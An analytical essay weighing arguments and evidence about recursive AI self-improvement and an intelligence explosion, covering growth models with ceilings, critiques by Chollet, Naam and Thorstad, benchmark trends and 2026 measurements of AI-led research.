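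A model's score can also depend on its harness, the software that passes the game to the model and sends back its moves. If a model does much better with a harness that helps it manage the information in its context, its main difficulty was probably keeping track of what it had learned rather than working out the rules.

A model that matched people on these games might still turn experience into skill less efficiently than they do. Leading language models have trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and Chollet's definition takes such experience into account. The test also can't show whether AI could learn much faster than people, because that would require problems that people can't already solve every time.

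## What does each model predict about self-improvement?

Without knowing how far above us performance can go, nobody can know how long it would take to get there. People who expect it to happen quickly usually argue that AI could design better AI. I. J. Good made this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once the machine existed.

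Good's argument depends on how much better each machine is than the last, which he didn't specify. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 percent better, which designs one 5 percent better, and the gains keep halving. Every machine improves on its designer, as Good expected, but none is more than about 21 percent better than the first.

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise by assuming that gains in intelligence bring proportional gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10 percent better than its designer, 73 redesigns produce a machine more than a thousand times better than the first. Chalmers concluded that, unless something prevents it, AI will go as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse.

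That sounds like the extension model, but Chalmers uses the mouse only to measure distance. His argument doesn't require a new kind of thinking at any step, so a long series of faster and larger human-like minds would satisfy it. It also doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. It works for any ability, as long as systems with more of it are better at making systems with still more, and the other abilities we care about rise along with it.

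To support his premise, Chalmers points out that small differences between people can have large effects on what they design. Alan Turing's mind was not so different from an average person's, yet he helped invent the computer, while the average person invented nothing important. This is some evidence that returns are high near the human level, but we can infer little from it about whether they stay high for 73 redesigns.

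Writers now call the process recursive self-improvement. The term can mislead because it suggests a program rewriting itself without help. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for cases ranging from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, whether the gains explode, merely speed up progress or soon fade.

### A simple equation for growth

Let I stand for how good AI is at AI research, with I = 1 at the start, and let t be time in years. The simplest model of self-improvement is

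dI/dt = c·I^p

where dI/dt is the rate at which ability grows. The constant c sets the pace at the start, and p represents the returns to self-improvement, meaning how much a gain in ability raises the rate of growth. When ability doubles, the rate is multiplied by 2^p.

If p is 1, doubling the ability doubles the rate, so ability grows by the same percentage every year. Chalmers's premise implies this ordinary exponential growth if every generation takes equally long to design. If p is 0.5, doubling the ability raises the rate by only 41 percent, so ability keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year.

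If p is above 1, the percentage growth rate itself rises. Suppose each machine is 10 percent better than its designer and works 10 percent faster. If the first redesign takes a month, the next takes about 0.91 months, the one after that 0.83, and so on. The total stays under 11 months, however many redesigns there are. In the equation this corresponds to p = 2, and with c = 1 the solution is I = 1/(1 − t), which reaches infinity after one year. A real redesign always takes some minimum time, so the equation must fail before then.

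A ceiling is the simplest correction. If K is the highest ability possible, the equation becomes

dI/dt = c·I^p·(1 − I/K)

The new factor is close to 1 while ability is far below the ceiling. It halves the rate when I is half of K, and it brings growth to a stop at K. With c = 1, the results are:

| Returns | Ceiling | Years to reach 5 | Years to reach 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2 | K = 10 | 1.02 | never |
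| p = 2 | K = 1000 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| p = 0.5 | K = 10 | 3.5 | never |
| p = 0.5 | K = 1000 | 2.5 | 54 |
| p = 0.5 | none | 2.5 | 43 |

The ceiling mainly determines how far growth goes, and its speed depends on the returns (p). With p = 2, lowering the ceiling from 1000 to 10 delays reaching 5 by only about 11 weeks. With the ceiling at 1000, lowering p from 2 to 0.5 makes it take three times as long to reach 5 and more than 50 times as long to reach 500.

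Neither model of superintelligence determines either number, so each is compatible with fast or slow growth. In the extension model, minds of a higher kind are possible, but engineers might need centuries to work out how to build them. The bounded-step model rules out such minds, but K may still be enormous, because extra speed, memory and copies also make AI better at research.

Sotala likewise distinguishes how high a limit is from how fast AI approaches it. He accepts that prediction has real limits, but thinks AI might still go from below human level to well above it in a short time.

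### How hard is each improvement?

The value of p depends on how quickly further improvements become difficult. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines the rate of improvement as the effort put into improving a system divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If the AI itself supplies the effort and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to ability, it offsets the extra effort and growth is only linear.

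Ramez Naam expects the difficulty of self-improvement to rise steeply. He followed his argument about quadratic problems with a post called *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*. In the passage that Gwern quotes, Naam describes how a reader, Paul Baumbart, plotted AI's improvement under several assumptions about difficulty. Naam reports that growth levelled off in almost every case where difficulty rose faster than ability, and he concludes that no runaway would occur.

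Like his earlier example, this assumes that each AI designs its successor from scratch. Suppose instead that research accumulates. Let the total work needed to reach ability I be I^d, so that d = 2 is Naam's quadratic case, and let an AI with ability I do I units of work a year. A little calculus then gives

dI/dt = I^(2 − d)/d

so p equals 2 − d. In the quadratic case p is zero, and ability rises by half a unit every year for ever. Growth is slow, but it doesn't level off. When d is 1.5, p is 0.5, as in the slow rows of the table. When d is 3, each unit takes longer than the last, though there is still no ceiling.

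Naam is right that a runaway needs favourable conditions. On these assumptions, it happens only if d is below 1, meaning that doubling an AI's ability takes less than twice as much total work. Research could meet this condition because a single idea can improve everything at once, whereas doubling the height of a wall takes at least twice as many bricks.

### Is intelligence bounded?

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, asks in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) what it would mean for intelligence to grow without limit. He begins by separating speed from intelligence. If a simulated world and everyone in it ran a thousand times faster, the inhabitants would notice nothing, because their clocks would have sped up too. People outside would see a thousand years of history pass in one. Speed could therefore explode without anyone becoming more intelligent, which is close to what the bounded-step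 model predicts.

For intelligence itself, Hutter relies on a definition that he developed with Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. An agent is intelligent to the extent that it achieves goals in a wide range of environments. As Sotala explains, the formal version imagines an agent that acts in steps and receives an observation and a reward after each one. Its score is

the sum over all computable environments of 2^(−k) × V

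where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and V is the reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. Simple environments therefore count for most. The weights add up to at most 1 and so does the score, which means that intelligence in this sense has an upper bound. The highest scorer is AIXI, an idealised agent of Hutter's that predicts by Solomonoff induction and then chooses the action with the best expected reward. No computer can run it, but a real system might come close to its score in many environments.

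Such a bound shows less than it seems to, because it results from the decision to put every reward between 0 and 1. The same progress can look nearly finished or explosive, depending on how it is measured. A player might win 90 percent of games, then 99 percent, then 99.9 percent. The winning percentage cannot exceed 100, and each gain is smaller than the last. But the player's losses fall tenfold each time, and the odds of winning rise from 9:1 to 99:1 to 999:1, with no upper limit.

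A real limit on self-improvement may also be too high to be reassuring. In his MIRI reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky accepts that even the smartest mind would eventually run out of atoms and usable energy. But he compares this limit to the heat of a supernova, which is finite but still far too hot for anyone to survive in a fire-resistant suit.

### Has science made only linear progress?

Chollet expects a self-improving AI to stagnate before long because self-improvement brings diminishing returns. Science is probably the best example we have of a process that improves itself, since scientists use earlier discoveries to make new ones. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), Chollet argued that scientific progress has been linear even though the number of scientists and engineers has grown exponentially. He doesn't accept the growing number of patents as evidence of faster progress, because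 it measures how many people work in a field, not how fast the field advances.

A simple example shows why linear progress in science would mean stagnation for AI. If each step of progress takes twice as much research as the one before, a workforce that doubles every decade will take one step per decade, so progress is linear. If an AI replaces the workforce, and its research ability equals the number of steps taken so far, progress slows sharply. After nine steps, the AI does nine units of research per decade, so the tenth step, which takes 2^10 units, needs about 114 decades. The twentieth step would take about 55,000 decades.

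The conclusion changes if the AI starts at one unit of research per decade and each step doubles that rate. After nine steps it can do 2^9 units per decade, so the tenth step takes two decades, and so does every step after it. We can't tell which case applies from historical records of steps and scientists, because they don't include how much each step would add to an AI's ability to do research.

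Chollet also has no unit for scientific progress. In the 2017 essay he writes that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century, that mathematics isn't moving much faster than in 1920, and that medicine has improved linearly for decades. Medical progress can at least be measured in years of life expectancy. But nobody can measure how much general relativity advanced physics, so calling the progress of physics "measurably linear" is more precise than anyone can justify.

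Yudkowsky broadly accepts Chollet's description of recent science, but he blames the slowdown on human institutions and on every new scientist having to learn the subject from the beginning. As an example of how badly people combine their abilities, he describes a chess game in which Kasparov alone beat thousands of people who discussed their moves on an online forum, guided by four chess masters. If a thousand more scientists add as little as a thousand more amateurs did to that team, linear progress from a growing workforce is better evidence of poor teamwork than of the difficulty of nature. AI systems that had to work together in large numbers would still face this problem.

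Chollet goes further in the 2017 essay, claiming that no complex real-world system grows exponentially, because other parts of the system always become bottlenecks. Yudkowsky refutes this general claim with the example of the world economy, which has kept growing exponentially because people found ways around shortages of important inputs. However, steady exponential growth needs only p = 1, and doubling every couple of decades is too slow to count as an explosion.

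They also disagree about whether brains limit AI research at all. Chollet says brains were never a significant bottleneck. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster but their computers did not, progress would speed up perhaps fiftyfold. Even he, then, expects progress to speed up much less than thinking. He guesses that computers a thousand times faster would speed up today's researchers by a factor of five at most.

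### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that AI could improve itself for a while, but doubts that growth would keep accelerating until AI was many times more intelligent than people. He thinks those who predict this have given too little evidence for such an extraordinary claim.

Thorstad expects good ideas to become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, in line with Amdahl's law, and physical limits on computing. Growth stops accelerating when any one of these obstacles becomes serious enough.

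The chip figures don't support him as clearly as they appear to. An eighteenfold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings. Over the same period, the number of transistors per chip doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort brought roughly five doublings of the result. Ideas became harder to find, but slowly enough that a process that fed its output back into research would have kept accelerating. The comparison is limited because chips don't do research and each new generation needed a more expensive factory.

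Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, citing a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues of tasks that include chess, Go and weather forecasting. Whether the gains in chess are linear again depends on the measure. Every extra 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds by ten, so the odds grow exponentially when the rating rises linearly. The argument is stronger for weather forecasting, because people value a forecast by how many days of useful warning it gives.

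Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's comparison between Turing and the average person. At best, the comparison shows that returns are high at one point on the scale, but sustained acceleration requires them to stay high throughout. This is Thorstad's best argument, since nobody has evidence from higher on the scale. But ability could still grow a good deal before returns fall. Twenty-four doublings would multiply it by nearly 17 million, so, as Gwern remarks, a human-level AI limited to a few dozen doublings would hardly be reassuring.

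### Estimating the returns

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has tried to estimate the returns on self-improvement. In a 2025 paper, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms while the number of computer chips stays the same. This is the fastest kind of explosion proposed, because it avoids the long wait for new chip factories.

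The key quantity is software efficiency. If it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number of better ones. Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. In the terms used above, r is 1/d, so p equals 2 − 1/r.

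In a follow-up paper that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a middle estimate of about 1.2 for r, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6 that includes both a runaway and a rapid fizzle. Even a small difference near 1 matters. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 11 percent less time than the one before it, and at r = 0.8 it takes about 19 percent more. If the first doubling takes a month, twenty doublings, which make software about a million times more efficient, would take a little over eight months at r = 1.2 and nearly 14 years at r = 0.8.

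The evidence for r comes mostly from the history of particular kinds of software. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI trends, estimated a value of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and higher values in some other fields. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* criticizes such estimates for relying on flawed data and on the "Jones model", a formula named after the economist Charles Jones that relates research effort to its results. Researchers are difficult to count, and the computing power available for experiments usually grew at the same time, so it is hard to know how much of the progress was due to people and how much to computers. If experiments need more chips as software improves, a high r in the past may not last once the supply of chips is fixed.

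Davidson and Houlden also include a ceiling. They guess that after AI can do all AI research, software could still become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient, partly because people learn using far less computation than leading AI systems, which suggests that current software is wasteful. In their model, r falls gradually as software approaches its limit, so a nearby ceiling slows growth from the start. The ceiling matters less in the equation with K, where the factor (1 − I/K) hardly slows growth until ability is most of the way to K.

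They also guess that automating the research would at first make software progress between 2 and 32 times faster. From these numbers, they estimate a 60 percent chance that AI would make more than three years' worth of progress, at the recent pace, in less than one year, and only about a 20 percent chance that it would make more than ten years' worth in that time. They acknowledge that much of this is guesswork, and the percentages mainly reflect their uncertainty about r. Still, plausible numbers can produce a large burst of progress that then runs out, a possibility people often overlook when they argue about whether there will be an explosion.

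### Four combinations

The ceiling can be near or far, and the returns can be high or low. Good and Yudkowsky expect high returns and a distant ceiling, so AI would improve quickly and by a large amount. Sotala names Bostrom alongside Yudkowsky as defending the possibility of a fast leap. High returns and a distant ceiling fit the extension model most naturally, and critics sometimes write as if this were the only version of the model.

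Naam argues that each improvement will be much harder than the last, but he places the limit far beyond human ability, imagining descendants who build a computer around a star. Posthuman minds could therefore be enormously powerful, though their ancestors would have a long time to anticipate them. Thorstad's argument is compatible with this view because it mainly concerns how long growth can accelerate.

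Chollet expects both a low ceiling and low returns. He thinks learning efficiency has an optimum and that bottlenecks will slow progress towards it. Vinding similarly considers later improvements to be refinements of what humans already have. But Chollet's ceiling applies to how efficiently a mind learns, and he could accept a much higher ceiling on what a civilization of such minds could achieve.

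High returns with a nearby ceiling would produce a short burst of improvement followed by a plateau. None of the writers discussed here defends this as the most likely outcome, although Davidson and Houlden's calculations give a similar result when the limit on software is low. This outcome deserves more attention from supporters of the bounded-step model. If human-like minds are the most general kind, and better software for them is easy to find once AI can look for it, the change could be over within a year or two.

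For a while, nobody could distinguish such a burst from the start of a much longer climb. With p = 2, ability doubles after 0.50 years if the ceiling is 1000 and after 0.58 years if it is 10. Uncertainty about c or p could easily hide a difference that small. Early acceleration is therefore evidence of high returns, but we can infer almost nothing from it about the ceiling.

### Would new abilities raise the returns?

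So far the equation applies equally to the extension model and the bounded-step model. The extension model can also include a sudden rise in returns from a new kind of ability. Language may have had this effect for our ancestors, who could then improve their tools much faster than any ape. A machine that gained an ability we lack might likewise begin to improve much faster than we would expect from its earlier record.

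Suppose that p is 0.5 until I reaches 4, which takes two years. A new ability then raises p to 2. The growth rate jumps eightfold, from 2 units a year to 16, and I reaches 500 three months later. Someone extrapolating from the first two years would have expected that to take another 41 years.

A supporter of the extension model can therefore accept every measurement of slow progress and still expect a leap. This makes the prediction hard to refute or support, because one can add a jump to any equation at any point. Supporters need an independent reason to expect a threshold.

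In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky looks to human evolution for evidence about the returns to "cognitive reinvestment", which means using intelligence to produce more intelligence. Brains use a lot of energy, so if each increase in brain size had helped our ancestors less than the last, natural selection should soon have stopped enlarging them. Instead, brains grew for millions of years. Yudkowsky infers that the benefit of extra brain tissue rose over that period, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving and could make better use of the tissue.

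The inference is reasonable, but the growth has other possible explanations. Meat and cooking may have made a large brain easier to feed. Early humans also competed with one another, so each increase in cleverness could have raised the level needed to keep up, even if further increases were no more useful than earlier ones for dealing with the rest of the world. Also, our ancestors' brains didn't design their successors, so even a correct estimate of how much extra brain tissue helped them would not give us the value of p for AI.

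A sudden acceleration in AI research would not be enough to confirm the extension model either. The pace might jump without any new kind of thinking when AI takes over the last task that still needs a person, because research would no longer have to wait for human work. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give an older AI system enough extra time, memory and computing power to make up for its slower pace. If it then matched the newer system's results, the newer system had gained only speed or capacity. If it never did, and people working with it couldn't either, the newer system might have an ability of the kind the extension model predicts.

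## What has happened as AI passed human performance?

Machines have already overtaken the best humans at several tasks, so we can check how long they took to go from weak to outstanding human performance, and whether progress slowed afterwards. Yudkowsky draws intelligence as a line from mouse to Einstein, on which this human range is tiny. On that picture, a machine improving at a steady pace should cross the range quickly and without a pause. If the best humans are instead close to the best possible performance, progress should slow at their level or just above it.

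The bounded-step model predicts such a slowdown only where headroom is also small, as Vinding believes it is in chess.

### How long did the crossing take?

Scott Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* spelled out a forecast of how fast AI would cross the human range. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach the level of an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's level the next day. Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* makes no such forecast.

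Alexander had found this convincing, partly because of Go. In September 2015, no program had yet beaten a professional in an even game, and six months later AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. But he concluded from longer records, which Katja Grace had collected for the research project AI Impacts, that machines usually take decades to get from mediocre human play to the top.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took 49 years to go from beginner level to surpassing the best humans. The first complete chess program, in 1957, apparently played like a human beginner, with a rating of about 800. In 2006, the program Rybka reached 2902, higher than any human rating before or since. The span is 40 years if it ends with Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997, though winning one match doesn't prove that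 Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. The starting point is uncertain because AI Impacts could not trace where the earliest ratings came from.

AI Impacts (2020) also gives times for other tasks:

| Task | Range crossed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to superhuman | about 50 |
| Checkers | beginner to superhuman | over 30 |
| Go | beginner to superhuman | over 30 |
| StarCraft (a video game) | beginner to high professional | about 20 |
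| ImageNet (sorting photographs) | untrained to trained person | 3 |

The ImageNet figure covers a narrower range than the others. The Go figure is a minimum, since AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) puts the start of the crossing at an unknown date before 1987.

These times depend on both how wide the human range is and how fast the machines were improving. Vinding notes that computing power grew about a millionfold while chess programs went from novice level to Kasparov's. A commenter on Alexander's essay points out that early programs searched blindly, so exponentially faster computers brought only steady gains. Human experts ignore most moves, and AlphaGo had also learned not to waste time on obviously bad ones.

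A better method can cross the same range much faster. AlphaGo Zero passed the best human Go players after three days of practice, although the research behind it had taken decades. So the 49 years that chess took are a poor guide to how long another method would take at another task.

### Why is the human range so wide?

Alexander still thought the records needed explaining. If all human brains have nearly the same design, why did machines take decades to get from the level of the weakest human players to that of the strongest?

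Grace attributes differences between people to the different harmful mutations they carry. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, but we don't learn from this how hard the machine was to design or how to improve it. Similarly, people could differ a great deal even if a better brain were very hard to design. Alexander replied that this explains why people vary, but not why the gap between an average person and Einstein isn't trivial compared with the gap between a mouse and an average person.

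Alexander also considered whether most people use only a small part of their brainpower for chess. He imagined a girl with an expensive gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks inside the game, and it manages only a few operations a second. A brain that evolved for climbing trees might be just as wasteful when it plays chess, and strong players might have found a way to use more of it. Alexander doubted this explanation because driving relies on skills the brain evolved for, such as recognising objects and moving around them, yet in 2017 self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

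Another possibility is that machines are far above us at some parts of a task and far below us at others, so that their overall score happens to fall within the human range. For years after Deep Blue's victory, a person and a computer playing as a team could beat either one alone at chess. Alexander was surprised that the average landed in the human range so often. A second commenter had a good explanation: we only hold contests between people and computers when both have a chance. Computers went almost at once from useless to superhuman at arithmetic and at recalling strings of digits, but such cases seldom appear in lists of crossing times.

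Finally, Alexander wondered whether the human range might be enormous, with Einstein as far from an average person as the average person is from a mouse. He tried a measure that compares an animal's brain size with its body size. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger than the step from chimpanzee to human by ratio (five times against three), but smaller by subtraction (2 points against 5). We can't tell from the measure which comparison is right, so it can't settle how wide the human range is.

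If the range is that wide, AI might take a long time to cross it in subjects such as science and politics. But Alexander worried that a wide range could also mean intelligence is easy to increase once a suitable design exists, because evolution produced humans from apes in a short time. A hydrogen bomb is similarly hard to invent but easy to enlarge.

Chess is weaker evidence for a wide range of intelligence than Vinding and Alexander suppose. A beginner rated 800 may reach 2000 after ten years of study, with the same brain. Much of the range in chess therefore comes from training, and a machine that takes decades to cross it is matching accumulated skill rather than differences in brain design.

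### Did progress slow down at the human level?

Chess also has the longest record of what happens after a machine passes the best human. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated programs since 1984, when the top program had 1631 points, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. The top rating rose by about 58 points a year until Rybka passed the human record in 2006, then by about 47 points a year until 2020, when it reached 3558. Progress slowed by about a fifth, but the programs kept improving without a pause and went more than 650 points past the human record.

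Language models have crossed the range of human performance faster. They did so within two years on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions on which guessing would give 25 percent and experts with doctorates get about 70 percent. Epoch AI lists a score of 35 percent for Claude 2 in July 2023 and 87 percent for Grok 4 in July 2025.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's hardest set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026. Epoch corrected the set in between, so the two tests were not exactly the same, but faulty problems could explain only a small part of the rise.

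Rises this steep fit Yudkowsky's expectation of a quick crossing. They can't show what happens afterwards, because no score can exceed 100 percent. On a test of 50 problems, a model that can solve 99 percent of such problems will get a perfect score about 60 percent of the time, and one that can solve 99.9 percent will do so about 95 percent of the time. The second model fails a tenth as often, but both could easily get the same score on a single test. Scores therefore level off even if ability keeps growing. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that AI systems reach the top within months on tests that researchers had expected to be challenging for years.

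METR measures AI ability on a scale with no maximum score. Its time horizon is the length of task that a model succeeds at 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, the horizon was about 4 minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Anthropic estimates that the horizon has recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months before.

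The early 2026 models did not clearly break with the trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend line, but well within the margin of error. Opus 4.6 was about on the line when he used the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time.

METR has since run short of long tasks. Anthropic quotes METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours, the most METR could measure without new tasks, so the latest results are consistent with either a slowdown or an acceleration. Even with longer tasks, the horizon couldn't cover problems that no human could ever solve, because a task's length is based on how long people take to do it. The horizon could keep doubling for years and we still wouldn't know whether AI had gained the kind of ability that the extension model predicts.

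The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one number. Epoch AI can add harder tests as models master the old ones, so the index has no fixed maximum. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Epoch finds that the top score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without this training improved by 6 points a year.

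The top score rose by about 15 points a year both in the 11 months before GPT-5 and in the 10 months after it. Given the uncertainty in Claude Fable 5's score, the later rate could be anywhere from 11 to 19 points a year, so we would have seen a doubling of the pace but could have missed a modest change. Epoch's table includes only models, so we can't use it to see where people would score.

The steady rise also required rapidly growing inputs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch's data to estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds about 15 points to its score, and that better algorithms can substitute for some of that computing power. If companies could no longer afford such increases, scores would rise more slowly even if the highest possible performance were still far away.

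Human data could also cause a slowdown, because the text that language models learn from contains few examples of anything better than the best human work. Under either view of superintelligence, a model might therefore have difficulty passing that level, at least until it was trained in another way, such as by trying solutions and checking them. The absence of a slowdown, as in chess, is more informative because it shows that the human level wasn't the ceiling for that task. It doesn't favour the extension model, though, since a faster search with more memory would have produced the same result.

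### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Good and Yudkowsky both expected progress to accelerate once AI did the research, so some researchers now try to measure how much of the research AI does. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that results on standard tests may not reflect how much of the real work AI has taken over. They propose tracking other quantities, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than people.

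In September 2026, Anthropic published its own measure, which rates research and engineering tasks from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works without any human. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at or above level 3, at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction.

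None of the work had reached level 5. Level 5, according to Mint, would require AI to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without human involvement. Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, so outsiders can't easily check them.

The ratings measure who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude instantly did the 26 percent of the work that it leads, and the rest took as long as before, Amdahl's law implies that the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true speed-up could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, since a person still has to supervise the tasks Claude leads.

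Surveying the staff is no more reliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines an Anthropic risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The review adds that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it, so the lack of any level 5 work doesn't rule out a large effect.

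Direct estimates of the pace of AI progress differ. METR's inspection of Anthropic suggested that the pace had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks. Epoch's index shows no doubling up to June 2026, and in September 2026 Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. These findings could all be correct if AI progress has accelerated mainly on tasks with clear instructions and easily checked answers.

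### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up while the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stay the same. In the simple growth equation, this means p is above 1, which isn't guaranteed even if AI does all the research.

Their test is whether one gain in ability leads to another at least as large. Suppose a new model scores one point higher on Epoch's index, and this raises total research effort by 15 percent. By their estimate, the efficiency of AI algorithms rises in proportion to research effort, so it also rises by about 15 percent. That is enough to add roughly one more point to the index, and the cycle can repeat without the gains shrinking. If each point raises research effort by less than 15 percent, every round adds less than the one before.

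Nobody has directly measured the percentage gain in productivity per index point, so the estimate compares two dates. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool Claude Code, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Claude Opus 4.8, the company's best model on the index by the end of May, scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A gain of 9 percent per point, compounded 16 times, comes to about fourfold.

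At 9 percent, each point leads to about 0.6 of a further point. AI research would then be sub-critical in Turing's sense, and the chain would die out after adding about 1.4 points. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI is probably not in a self-sustaining acceleration yet. They also think the staff's fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower figure would make the loop even weaker.

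However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. Suppose productivity rose by half over the first ten points, then reached four times its original level over the last six. The average gain would still be 9 percent per point, but productivity would have risen by about 18 percent with each of the last six points, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64 percent of the cases Anthropic examined, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. This suggests AI's help now extends beyond writing code.

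The threshold is also uncertain because it rests on the assumption that research effort and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below their rough estimate of 9 percent. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may well be more than tripling each year.

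In a July note for METR (2026), two of the economists called the calculation "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their threshold is more useful than their conclusion because AI companies can use it to decide what to measure. Better data on spending and productivity could show whether the loop has become strong enough to meet that threshold.

An acceleration could also be brief, because Amdahl's law applies here too. If two parts of the training process each use half the computing power and AI can improve only one of them, it can at best halve the total computing power needed. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other part. Some algorithms are also close to their limits. If a program already uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency, further improvement can at most double its speed.

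Or AI might improve rapidly at a narrow set of tasks. Cunningham and colleagues expect the strongest feedback on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as software and much of mathematics. An AI that gets better at these tasks may also get better at improving AI, without becoming much more useful in a hospital or a government. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, likewise doubts that a general superintelligence would soon follow, since many skills require practice in the real world. But even a narrow system might discover a way for AI to learn from very few examples while it works. AI might then need much less practice, and rapid progress in software could spread to everything else.
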